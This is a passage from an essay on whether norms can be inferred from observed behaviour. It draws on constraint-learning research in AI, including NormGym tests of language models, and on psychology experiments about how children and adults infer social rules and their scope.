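|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Five | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

With five norms in force, the learner had found about four by the end, but had also accepted roughly nine that nobody was following. With one norm in force, it found that norm in a little over half the runs and again accepted around nine false ones. The learner found more of the real norms as it observed for longer, but precision fell because false ones accumulated faster.

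Some of these errors are fairly minor. The list contains seven versions of a rule against moving when the river is dirty, which differ only in how dirty it has to be, and a learner that accepts a version close to a true norm is not far wrong. In the lawn example, one explanation could become more likely only if another became less likely. Oldenburg and Tan's learner instead updates each candidate separately to keep the computation manageable, so finding a norm that fully explains the agents' behaviour does not lower its confidence in similar norms.

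Other errors come from circumstances. The learner sometimes wrongly concluded that agents must not move when more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so the agents never had the chance to break the supposed rule. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions", and they are common in ordinary life too.

The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers were obliged to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. It tended to conclude that the obligation did not exist, when it was merely hard to meet. Oldenburg and Tan point out that many human obligations are hard to fulfil but still apply.

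The conditions favoured the learner. The true norms were on the list, the experienced agents had no doubts about them, and the learner correctly assumed that the agents shared them. But the list contained only norms, so the learner could explain the agents' behaviour only by norms and their interest in apples, not by habit.

In a separate experiment, three learners started with no shared norms and tried out tentative ones while watching each other. They converged on several, many of them pointless, such as not moving when facing east. Each learner took the norms the others were trying out as evidence of a rule and then obeyed it, which gave the others more evidence. Learners who mistakenly infer a rule can therefore create the regularity they think they have observed. Since these learners count every violation as a loss to themselves, they may also have created something like a norm.

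### More tasks and more demonstrators

Ten walks from one gate to one door are a poor sample because they all have the same aim. If a learner sees people pursue many different aims in the same place, whatever they all avoid is less likely to be a by-product of any one aim. For example, people cooking, cleaning or looking for their keys in the same kitchen have different aims, but none of them wants to break the plates.

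Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalised for it, and the experts avoided them. When the learner saw one expert make one journey, it inferred walls that did not exist, enough to block more than half of the ten journeys in the test. When it saw all ten journeys together, it recovered the maze almost perfectly. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them did not work, probably because each learner forbids places its own expert had no reason to visit. If nine learners forbid a place, the average can forbid it too, even though the tenth expert walked there. When the data are pooled, one expert's visit is enough to show that a place is allowed.

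Chou and colleagues counted how many possible constraints a few demonstrations can rule out. A grid of 25 squares has about 33.5 million possible sets of forbidden squares. After four demonstrations, 256 of these sets were still consistent with where the demonstrators had gone. The learner could also use the shorter routes that the demonstrators had passed up, each of which must contain at least one forbidden square. This reduced the 256 sets to 3.

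No further task could separate the last three, because they differed over two squares and no journey in the grid had a shortcut that passed through just one of them. Chou and colleagues also proved more generally that demonstrations can establish with certainty only the outer shell of a forbidden region, at most one step deep. To reach the middle of the lawn, a walker has to cross its edge, so a ban on the edge alone would explain why nobody takes the shortcut. A learner that forbids the whole lawn has therefore filled in the middle from an assumption about what forbidden regions look like, such as that they have no holes.

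### How much variety is enough?

According to Kim and colleagues, demonstrations determine the constraint exactly if there are as many distinct experts as there are pairs of a state and an action. Each expert must behave optimally and lose something by respecting the constraint, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. A model of the college with 100 squares and four possible steps from each would need 400 such experts. Kim and colleagues consider this requirement too demanding and call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems.

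They offer a weaker guarantee instead. If the tasks are a random sample from some population, a learner that has seen enough of them will be about as safe as the experts, on average, on new tasks from the same population. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, although halving the permitted error requires four times as many tasks. This guarantee would be enough for a college that wants a robot to behave like the people who walk there now, but it would not cover August if all the demonstrations came from term time.

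*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the conditions for pooling more precise. It shows that if tasks differ along only a few underlying dimensions, not every task has to cover every state, but the tasks that visit any given state must together vary along all of those dimensions. In its experiments, estimates from a single task sometimes reversed a preference in states the expert had not visited, and pooling corrected this. The environments were synthetic, so it remains open whether the method works on records of real behaviour.

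In some settings a single observation is enough to identify a constraint. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots carrying furniture, only one of which can see an obstacle. When that robot swerves, the other works out where the obstacle is. If the obstacle is a circle of known size, the swerve determines its exact position, provided that the obstacle caused the swerve and the robot was free to move in enough directions. But the second robot already knows what its partner would otherwise have done, what form the constraint takes, and which other constraint (keeping a set distance from each other) might have caused the swerve. An observer watching people on a lawn has to guess all of this.

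When the learner knows less, more data can stop helping. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers that repeatedly plan a fixed number of steps ahead. A controller's objective can be impossible to recover because too few actions were observed or because of the structure of its policy, and more observations cannot fix the second problem. A new observation helps only if it rules out an objective that fitted all the earlier ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what remains undetermined about a reward even when the demonstrator's behaviour is fully known. One can add amounts that cancel out over a journey, such as a bonus for reaching a bench and an equal penalty for leaving it, or change the reward for anything the demonstrator has no chance of doing. If a ban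 keeps everyone off the lawn, their walks cannot show how bad it would be to cross it.

Changing the environment can expose some of these differences. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), any environment can be changed slightly in two ways so that only the true reward, give or take a constant, works in both versions. A reward that explains everything a learner has seen in one environment may therefore fail after a small change. The paper addresses this by restricting the kinds of reward that the learner considers. But the result also suggests that demonstrations in a few well-chosen environments could reveal more than thousands in one.

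*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recovers the whole set of constraints that fit the expert's behaviour, leaving the ambiguity unresolved. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) looks directly for a policy that makes the demonstrations likely, without trying to find the constraints. Zhang and colleagues review the methods that learn constraints through reinforcement learning and observe that few of them have any guarantee of accuracy.

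Even the strongest of these results would not settle the question about the lawn. They all concern the values of a function, such as the penalty for being in a given place or whether an action is allowed there. A norm, a habit and a dislike can all correspond to the same function. Recovering it perfectly would therefore show exactly what people avoid and how much they would give up to avoid it, but not why they avoid it.

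### What everybody avoids

Demonstrations from varied conditions can rule out explanations that depend on the conditions that varied. If people also keep off the grass in dry weather, wet grass can't explain why they do it. If people with opposed tastes all keep off it, neither can a dislike that only some of them have. But varying the conditions can't rule out an explanation that applies to everyone everywhere.

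Some of these survivors are realistic. Cooks avoid touching hot pans, whatever they are making and whichever kitchen they are in, even when using a bare hand would be quicker than finding a cloth. A learner with demonstrations from a thousand kitchens would infer a constraint against touching hot pans with great confidence. But people avoid touching them because it hurts, not because they think it is morally wrong. The learner is most confident about what everyone avoids, and much of that is painful, disgusting or dangerous.

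A universal habit is less likely to last, at least when it is inconvenient. If everyone at the college wastes two minutes on every trip and nobody would mind if they stopped, somebody will eventually cut across, and others will follow. So when an inconvenient pattern persists for years among people with different tastes and errands, a norm is a better guess than a habit. To make this inference, a learner would need to know how people behave before it saw any demonstrations. The inference is also weaker when the inconvenience is small, as it is for many customs.

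Using varied demonstrations can also make a learner miss real norms, because many norms are local. If the learner pools walks from several colleges and treats as forbidden only what everybody avoids, it will miss a rule that one college follows and its neighbours ignore. The learner could treat each college separately, but it would then lose the variety that was supposed to distinguish norms from local circumstances.

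Reactions to violations are more informative. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested language models as newcomers to simulated cafés, libraries and shops, each with an arbitrary hidden norm, such as leaving only by the left door. A newcomer can physically break the norm, but then receives a red cross that everyone can see. This separates what is possible from what the community permits. The red crosses also separate norms from shared habits. To test this, Li and colleagues took eight norms that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had already handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit, such as pausing after every step. Nobody received a red cross for departing from the habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight. In one of the other two cases, it interpreted the pauses as queueing and giving way, and missed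 the real rule about which door to use.

Without such signals, the models learned very little. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. This is partly because they used the evidence poorly. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without receiving a red cross, but revised this belief only after receiving one itself. Compliance is also weak evidence, since one agent walking to the left-hand door is consistent with dozens of rules and with no rule at all.

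Penalties also have limits as evidence of norms. *NormGym* defines a norm as whatever brings a penalty, so the demand made by Hart's gunman would count as one. And when everybody keeps a norm, nobody is penalised, so Li and colleagues had to include at least one agent that ignored the norm for the newcomer to learn from. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* lists how to detect prohibitions without any enforcement as a separate research question. One approach it describes estimates how likely a prohibition is from how consistently agents have complied in the past, so a universal habit would score as highly as any norm.

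## Do people read norms off what others do?

Visitors to a foreign country are in much the same position as a machine that infers constraints from behaviour. Nobody gives them a list of the local norms, and they mostly see people going about their business. Yet within a few days they usually know whether to tip and which side of the escalator to stand on. If people can learn norms by watching, perhaps behaviour contains enough evidence for a machine to learn them too. Psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly in children.

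### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists use the word "norm" in two senses. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, while an injunctive norm is what most of them think one should do. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) illustrates the difference with a cinema where most people litter although the group thinks littering is wrong. An injunctive norm is a fact about people's opinions, so a whole group can share one and still be mistaken about what is right. Someone who watches ten people walk round a lawn sees the descriptive norm directly but has to infer the injunctive one, if there is one.

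What people do usually matches what they approve of, so each is a fair guide to the other. Turner and colleagues made the two conflict in an experiment with 44 three-year-olds, who watched videos of five adults getting a toy out of a box. The first four adults used a slow method with pointless steps, and the fifth used a method more than three times as fast. Depending on the condition, the first four then reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or indifference. The children preferred to copy the slow method whatever the reaction. With only eleven children in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the reactions. Copying a method also doesn't show that a child judges it to be right, since the child may simply assume that four adults know how the box works. Adults seem to give more weight to injunctive norms, meaning what people approve of, when these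 conflict with what people do.

### Hibbles and Glerks

University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* describes an experiment by Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho that tested whether children also think people *should* do what is common. The researchers invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed only in harmless ways, such as what they ate, what music they listened to and which toys they played with. Participants judged the behaviour of individuals who either acted like their own group or didn't, such as a Hibble playing with a Glerk toy. The participants were adults and children in three age groups, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 13.

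The children thought it was bad for a Hibble to behave like a Glerk. The tendency weakened with age, and the adults judged differently. When asked why, many of the children used the language of rules. *Children are little conformists by nature*, a BOLD article by one of the researchers, gives the example "Hibbles are not supposed to play with that!" Roberts and other colleagues later repeated the experiment in China, where children disapproved of nonconformity more strongly than American children did.

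Nobody had told the children that Hibbles must play with Hibble toys, but the experimenters' wording may have suggested a norm, so the children may not have inferred it from the regularity alone. Adults often use sentences like "Hibbles listen to this kind of music" to state rules, as when a parent tells a child that "we don't eat with our fingers". The children judged nonconformists less harshly when the researchers introduced the characters as individuals ("This one listens to this kind of music") rather than as a group. Demonstrations resemble the individual introductions, because they show particular walkers taking the path without a general statement about what walkers do.

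Another result makes it doubtful that the children were detecting social norms at all. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports studies with 747 participants, children aged 4 to 9 and adults, who judged members of invented groups of people and invented kinds of animal. The children thought it was wrong for an animal to behave unlike the rest of its kind, as they did for people. Animals don't hold each other to standards of taste, so the children may have meant something closer to "this is a poor example of its kind", which doesn't imply a norm, than "this animal has broken a rule".

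### One act with a piece of junk

In the Hibble experiments, the children knew that a whole group behaved in a certain way. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) tested whether children would infer a norm from a single act by one person. There were two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds in a German city.

In the second experiment, an adult rummaged in a rubbish bag, pulled out a piece of bark and a hooked branch, laughed at them, and used the branch to pull the bark towards herself. A sleeping puppet then woke up and moved the bark with the same branch, held differently. Both methods had the same result, so neither was better. Each child saw four such episodes with different objects and received a score from 0 to 4 for how often they objected.

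For some children, the adult said "Look!" and performed the act for them. For others, she was a stranger at the next table who ignored them and moved the object either deliberately or by accident, with an "Oops!" The first experiment was similar, except that the objects came from the adult's own bag and some were proper tools.

| How the adult acted | Average protest, first experiment | Average protest, second experiment |
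|---|---|---|
| Deliberately, for the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, ignoring the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The children objected about as often after happening to witness a deliberate act as after a lesson, and much less often after an accident. Schmidt and colleagues call them "promiscuous normativists". They point out that the children inferred how things ought to be from how things are, an inference that philosophers since David Hume have held to be invalid. The norm could not have come from the adult, who had made up the act on the spot.

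In the second experiment, the children objected in fewer than a quarter of the episodes even when the act was deliberate, though Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were too shy to speak up. The score counts "You should not do it this way!", but also silently showing the puppet the first method, or telling the adult that the puppet "does it differently", which need not imply that the puppet did anything wrong. The difference between deliberate and accidental acts is harder to explain away, since the children saw the same movement in both cases.

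Scobee and Sastry's maximum-likelihood learner could make the same mistake as the children. Suppose there are two equally good ways to move a piece of bark, and the only demonstration uses one. Forbidding the other would reduce the gap between predicted and observed behaviour by about 0.7, far above the 0.1 threshold below which they stop adding constraints. The learner would also make this inference from the accident, unless somebody had removed accidents from the data.

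Young children treat norms they have created themselves in a similar way. In a study by Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), children protested when a newcomer broke such norms, and how much they had collaborated on the norms seemed to make no difference.

### Norms as what people share

Adults can do better than this because they consider other explanations. Someone who sees a stranger carry a tray across a cafeteria may conclude either that people there should return their trays or that the stranger likes to be tidy. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposes that people tell the two apart by assuming that everyone in a setting shares its norms, while desires belong to individuals. The learner that Tan later built with Oldenburg uses the same assumption about norms.

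The lawn example shows how this could work. Suppose three in ten people dislike grass and always keep off it, and the rest take the path with probability 0.12 unless a norm keeps them off the lawn. Without a norm, each walker takes the path with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12, or 0.384. With a norm, the probability is 1. A visitor who initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a norm should raise this to 22 per cent after seeing one person take the path, and to more than 99.9 per cent after seeing ten people do so. Dislike of grass could easily explain one walker's choice, but it is very unlikely to explain the choices of ten independent walkers.

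This inference fails if the walkers' reasons are not independent, as on the rainy morning. A learner that counted everything people share as a norm would also count avoiding wet grass and hot pans.

Tan and Ong tested their proposal on 200 American adults, using two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table, while Casey watches and may or may not ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street in front of Darcy, who may or may not ask Avery to pick it up. Some participants judged how likely it was that the norm existed and that each character wanted the tray returned or the paper dropped. Others judged how people would act if they had certain desires, if the norm existed, or both. Tan and Ong used these answers to set the numbers in their models. They then asked a separate group of participants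 what they would conclude from what the characters did, and tested how well the models predicted their answers.

The three main models differ in how a norm affects behaviour:

- *Fully connected*: the norm affects what people want, and also affects what they do directly. Someone may return a tray reluctantly because one should.
- *Joint effect*: the norm and people's desires both affect what they do, but the norm does not change their desires. Tan and Ong compare this to Kant's distinction between duty and desire.
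- *Desire mediation*: the norm affects what people do only by changing what they want, as in Hume's view that only desires move people to act.

Tan and Ong also tried simpler models that left out either norms or desires. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average conclusions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
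| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The participants' other answers favoured the fully connected model. They thought people would be more likely to want to return a tray if there was a norm of doing so, which counts against the joint-effect model. They also thought the norm would make people more likely to return it whether or not they wanted to, which counts against desire mediation. But in the tray story, both of those models made better predictions than the fully connected one, and a model with no norms did as well as the fully connected one. The fully connected model came first only in the litter story, and its lead over the joint-effect model across both stories was tiny (0.939 against 0.931). Tan and Ong suspect that people differ in how they think about norms, so the averages don't show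 which model fits which person.

The experiment better supports a simpler claim, that people combine evidence from different individuals. Participants thought the norm less likely to exist after Bailey left the tray, but more likely again if Casey then asked Bailey to return it. The same calculation applies to the lawn. Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a norm, and that people cross the grass 20 per cent of the time if there is a norm and 60 per cent if there isn't. Seeing somebody cross should lower the probability of a norm to 25 per cent. If bystanders object to 30 per cent of crossings when there is a norm and only 1 per cent when there isn't, a single objection should then raise it to 91 per cent. The objection is not conclusive, because the bystander may be expressing a personal preference, and Tan and Ong's models allow for this by giving Casey desires too.

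Even young children seem to treat a norm differently from somebody's preference. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, three-and-a-half-year-olds chose the option they wanted to use, then heard from a six-year-old girl either what one does or what she preferred. They gave up their own choice more readily for a norm than for a preference. But the two messages differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell what made the children conform.

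In Tan and Ong's experiment, the researchers stated a norm in words and asked participants how likely it was to exist, so participants did not have to discover it themselves. Many were certain that it existed before they had seen anybody act, and for this reason Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a more alien setting. They also set descriptive norms aside and treat as a separate question how people might infer an injunctive norm from a descriptive one, which is the question a constraint learner would have to answer.

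### Neighborhood X

People may also adapt to what others do without changing their minds about what is right. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) introduced 99 Boston-area children aged 9 to 11 to an invented place called Neighborhood X. Half saw a slideshow of eleven scenes in which the residents behaved well, and half saw the same residents behaving badly. For example, a woman either cleaned graffiti off a park wall or sprayed it on.

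The children then estimated how many people in Neighborhood X would do five things. Three had not appeared in the slideshow: recycling, helping an elderly neighbour carry groceries, and keeping a package meant for another household. The children who had seen the bad behaviour expected more bad behaviour in general, including kinds they had not seen. Each child also divided 13 quarters (25-cent coins) with an unnamed child from the neighbourhood. The typical gift was six quarters after the pleasant slideshow and five after the unpleasant one. It had been six for a child in the participants' own neighbourhoods. When the researchers later asked for help with a tedious coding task, the slideshow made no clear difference to how much the children did.

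The children also rated how acceptable the five behaviours were, from "Never OK" to "Always OK", before and after the slideshow. Their ratings did not change. A child who had just seen a neighbourhood full of litterers still thought littering was wrong, even if they gave the children who lived there less money.

This result seems to conflict with the Hibble experiments, in which children treated common behaviour as right. One likely reason is that the Boston children already had firm views about littering, whereas nobody has prior views about which toys are proper for a Hibble. The Boston children's initial answers were so uniform that they had little room to change, and the study could have missed a small shift. Schroeder and colleagues also asked only what the children thought was acceptable, not what the residents of Neighborhood X thought. A child could have inferred an injunctive norm,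 that people there don't mind litter, and still have disapproved of littering. The smaller gifts might also have had another cause, such as dislike of the residents or a wish to punish them.

Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, looked more directly at how the commonness of a behaviour affects moral judgement. Their two studies included 234 American children aged 6 to 9. In the first, the researchers described behaviours as common or uncommon, then asked the children whether people should behave that way, how good or bad the behaviour was, whether it deserved punishment, and whether they would do it themselves. Hearing that a behaviour was common affected the children's average ratings more than hearing that it was uncommon. This held for good and bad conventional behaviour and for health precautions during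 the COVID-19 pandemic, but not for personal preferences.

In the second study, the children gave their opinions before and after learning how common a behaviour was, and did not consistently change them. So commonness can influence what a child thinks is right, but a child who already has an opinion will often keep it. The exception for personal preferences contrasts with the Hibble results, where musical taste was one of the things children policed. Perhaps children treat a taste as optional until someone presents it as a defining trait of Hibbles.

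### Why the common seems right

The tendency partly persists in adulthood. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) reviews a large body of evidence that children and adults confuse what is common with what is allowed or required. In one study, adults from 30 European countries rated how common and how justifiable various questionable behaviours were, such as casual sex and paying cash to avoid taxes. The more common they thought a behaviour was, the more justifiable they tended to find it. However, people's moral views could also affect how common they think a behaviour is. People who see nothing wrong with avoiding tax may do it themselves and have friends who do, which would make it seem more common to them.

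Another study avoided this problem by inventing a hunting tool called a "stagnar". Adults saw stagnars of different lengths and learned how good each was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar afterwards depended both on which lengths were good and on which they had seen most often. Since the researchers controlled what people saw, the frequencies must have influenced the judgement. But "good" here meant good for hunting, not morally good, and adults did not share the children's disapproval of unusual Hibbles. Together, these results suggest that frequency still affects what adults regard as normal, but that adults are less inclined than children to condemn those who depart from it.

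Heyes used this evidence against the view that humans inherit a mental mechanism specialised for norms. In the best-known version, by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, the mechanism detects signs of a norm in other people's behaviour, works out its content and stores it as a rule. Heyes argued that if such a mechanism had evolved to pick out what is required, the mere frequency of a behaviour should not distort its results throughout life. A defender could reply that wrongly treating something as a norm did little harm in our ancestors' circumstances, so erring in that direction was an advantage. Heyes thought this reply would be an evasion unless someone specified the circumstances and showed that people now make the same mistake in similar ones.

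In Heyes's own view, general-purpose learning plays a larger role. In several studies, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then found out whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, which also responds to food and money, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. If agreeing with others is rewarding in itself, people will drift towards what is common even when nobody requires it.

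Another possible cause is how people explain regularities. The psychologists Tworek and Cimpian suggested that people explain patterns mainly by the inherent features of the things involved, and neglect history and circumstance. For example, the first explanation that comes to mind for giving roses on Valentine's Day is that roses are beautiful, which easily leads to the thought that roses are a good thing to give. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this account. Similarly, someone who sees people avoiding a lawn may think that lawns aren't for walking on, and never consider that the grass was wet when people started using the path.

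### Detecting norms or inventing them

These findings give some hope that a machine might learn to infer norms from conduct, since people do so, often quickly and from little evidence. Tan and Ong describe the inference with the same kind of probability calculation that constraint learners use. But the findings could also mean that people often make this inference wrongly. In that case, their readiness to make it would help explain why they conform. It would not show that they have found a norm, let alone a good one.

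The second conclusion fits the experiments better, at least where conduct is the only evidence. Schmidt and colleagues removed every other clue, and the children defended a norm that existed only in their own minds. Tan and Ong's participants reasoned more sensibly, but they had a stated norm, a bystander who might object, and a lifetime's experience of trays and litter. Children in ordinary life also have much more evidence than conduct. In Heyes's account, normative behaviour consists of compliance, enforcement and commentary, and demonstrations usually contain only compliance. Adults teach children norms, and also unintentionally reveal their attitudes through casual remarks about other people or the tone of those remarks. The fact that people learn norms therefore does not show that they could have learned them from compliance alone.

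The researchers designed situations in which the inference would fail, and none of these experiments measures how often it succeeds elsewhere, so they don't show that it is usually wrong. When an adult deliberately does something in an oddly specific way in front of a child, there is often a right way to do it, as with cutlery or greetings. A wrong guess also does the child little harm, since somebody will usually correct it by laughing or explaining. A machine could safely guess as freely as a child only if people corrected it as readily.

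Some of these guesses do harm before anyone corrects them. Roberts gives the example of children who believe that girls don't play with trucks and conclude that girls shouldn't. They then disapprove of a girl who does, and she may put the truck down. BOLD's article adds that children are somewhat more accepting even of someone who stamps on animals if the rest of that person's group does it too. Children's readiness to infer that what is common is right doesn't justify the inference, and whether anything else could is a separate question. A learner trained on recordings from the playground might well infer a constraint from girls passing up the trucks. That inference would correctly reflect the children's disapproval, which arose because they mistook a habit for a rule.

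## How do learners decide how far a rule reaches?

A visitor who correctly infers that the college has a norm about its lawn must still work out which acts, people and situations it covers. The norm may forbid only walking on the grass, or also letting a dog loose on it. It may apply to everybody or only to students, as at many Oxford and Cambridge colleges, where fellows may cross the lawn. The examples people see usually fit several of these possibilities. To explain how people choose among them, the philosopher Shaun Nichols and several collaborators have used a principle of probability that constraint inference also relies on. But their participants saw acts labelled as violations, and the principle has the opposite effect when a learner sees only people who comply.

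### The size principle

Suppose a friend rolls a die out of sight and calls out the results. The die has either four sides or ten, and the first five rolls are all 4 or lower. Both dice could produce these numbers, but the probability of this exact sequence is (1/4)⁵ with the four-sided die and (1/10)⁵ with the ten-sided die. The rolls therefore favour the four-sided die by (10/4)⁵, or about 98 to 1. One roll of 4 or lower would have favoured it by only 2.5 to 1, and a single 7 would have ruled out the four-sided die.

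More generally, if a hypothesis $h$ covers $k$ equally likely cases, the probability of $n$ examples that all fit it is

$$P(\text{examples}\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^n.$$

Under the size principle, the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples gains the most support from them, and its advantage over broader hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of examples. The principle also helps to explain how people learn words. Someone who hears a new word applied to three Dalmatians will guess that it means Dalmatians, although it could mean dogs.

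The principle assumes the examples are a random sample of what the hypothesis covers. If the friend calls out only the low rolls, the lack of high ones is no evidence about the die.

### Doing and allowing

Many moral rules forbid an act but don't require people to stop others from doing it. A rule against stealing, for example, doesn't oblige anyone to prevent theft. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their outcomes, find this puzzling, because a theft is just as bad for the victim whoever could have prevented it. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that the size principle can explain why children interpret rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would, even when they have little evidence.

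Suppose a college porter tells off four people for trampling the grass. The rule may forbid only trampling, or it may forbid letting the grass come to harm, including by leaving the gate open to stray dogs. If the wider rule were in force, the porter would probably also have told someone off about the gate, so the four cases favour the narrower rule. If trampling makes up a third of the ways to break the wider rule, they favour the narrower one by 3⁴, or 81 to 1.

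May (2023) explains in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* that recorded conversations suggest adults mostly correct children for what they do. Nichols also applies the argument to intentions. A child may make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing that the classmate will cry. If adults object only to the first kind of case, the size principle favours a rule against causing distress on purpose.

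This argument works only if adults' objections are a fair sample of what they consider wrong. A parent is more likely to notice a child breaking a vase than a child failing to stop a brother from breaking it. If parents would condemn such failures but overlook them, their silence shows little about the rule. May also points out that people often wrong each other by omission, such as by not repaying debts, leaving dishes unwashed or forgetting birthdays. Nichols's theory allows for wider rules when learners see people condemn omissions, but it has to explain both these rules and the narrower ones that cover only actions.

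Another difficulty is that people need surprisingly little evidence to conclude that a rule is narrow. Nichols and his collaborators found that participants who saw one person violate a rule by deliberately causing an outcome already concluded that the rule did not cover allowing that outcome. But in the lawn example, one trampling favours the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people also have expectations about what rules are like, learned from other rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called such an expectation an overhypothesis. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each can guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag after seeing one.

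Ayars and Nichols tested in three studies whether experience with other rules changes how far people think a new rule reaches. In the first, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three that also forbade allowing it. Those who had learned the wider rules were more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing its outcome too. In the second, learning three wider rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, participants who had seen examples of laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. These results show that experience can change people's expectations about rules, but not that the usual expectation came from experience, because an innate bias could also be adjustable.

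### Whom a rule binds

Rules differ in the people they cover as well as the acts. Turnbull reported that the Mbuti, a people of the Congo, thought it wrong to steal from one another but acceptable to steal from villagers. Some psychologists attribute such rules to a tribal bias that leads people to assume norms apply only within a group. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether the size principle could explain them instead.

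In one study, 480 adults were told about an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks, the names used in the earlier experiments on children. About a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants then watched a video that picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one "This is against the rule." They judged whether other islanders were breaking the rule too. The violators' group made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the island's population. If the rule applied to everyone, all four violators would be unlikely to come from a small minority by chance, but could easily come from a large majority.

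The table shows how often participants applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from the other group. The second column gives the prediction for an unbiased learner, who first treats a rule for one group and a rule for everyone as equally likely, then applies the size principle. The last column comes from a second study of 120 children aged 5 to 8, which used only two of the group sizes.

| Violators' group as share of the island | Unbiased learner | Adults | Children |
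|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults responded to group size as the principle predicts, but extended the rule to the other group much more often than the unbiased learner would. In the 20 per cent condition, 42 per cent of their answers even applied the rule to a purple, spiky visitor from elsewhere. Partington and colleagues describe this as a prior bias towards inclusive rules.

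However, a fixed bias towards inclusive rules does not fit the adults' answers well. If the percentages reflect how strongly adults believed that the rule applied to everyone, their starting odds in favour of an inclusive rule must have been about 240 to 1 in the 20 per cent condition, but only about 2 to 1 in the 80 per cent condition. Adults therefore seem to have favoured inclusive rules and also given group size less weight than it has in the formula. This may have been reasonable, since the experimenters chose the four examples and participants had no guarantee that the choice was random.

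Among the children, only the older ones responded to group size in their judgements. The 7- and 8-year-olds restricted the rule to the violators' group in 33 per cent of answers when the violators came from the small minority, compared with 18 per cent when they came from the majority. The 5- and 6-year-olds did so in 8 and 15 per cent of answers, respectively, and mostly applied the rule to everyone in both cases. These percentages exclude the answers, about a fifth of the total, in which a child did not apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the violators' own group. When asked to state the rule in words, the children as a whole did respond to group size, giving a rule for one group 45 per cent of the time in the minority condition and 31 per cent in the majority condition.

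In the earlier experiments, the youngest children most readily tied behaviour to a group. Those children had heard general statements about what Hibbles do, whereas the children in this study saw individuals break a rule. Young children may therefore have no general tendency to think that norms apply only within a group.

Some bias towards broader rules is unavoidable. The narrowest rule that fits the examples forbids ribbons only to the four islanders in the video, and a learner guided only by the size principle would adopt it. A few children came close to this, saying for example that only certain Glerks could not wear hats. Everyone else must have had some reason beyond the examples to expect a rule to apply more widely.

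People also use disagreement to judge how widely a rule applies. In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols argues that this is how they come to think that some rules hold universally and others only for particular groups. May gives the example of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month and then hears characters in films call it a summer month. The child can conclude that both claims are right, each for its own hemisphere. Similarly, someone who hears people disagree about marriage between cousins may come to think that the rule varies between societies.

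Counting violations and disagreements probably does not explain every change in a rule's scope. American attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades across age groups and religious denominations. May attributes much of this to people whose children or friends came out, and who then found it inconsistent to accept them while condemning other gay people. These people changed their minds without seeing a new sample of violations.

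### What the rules leave out

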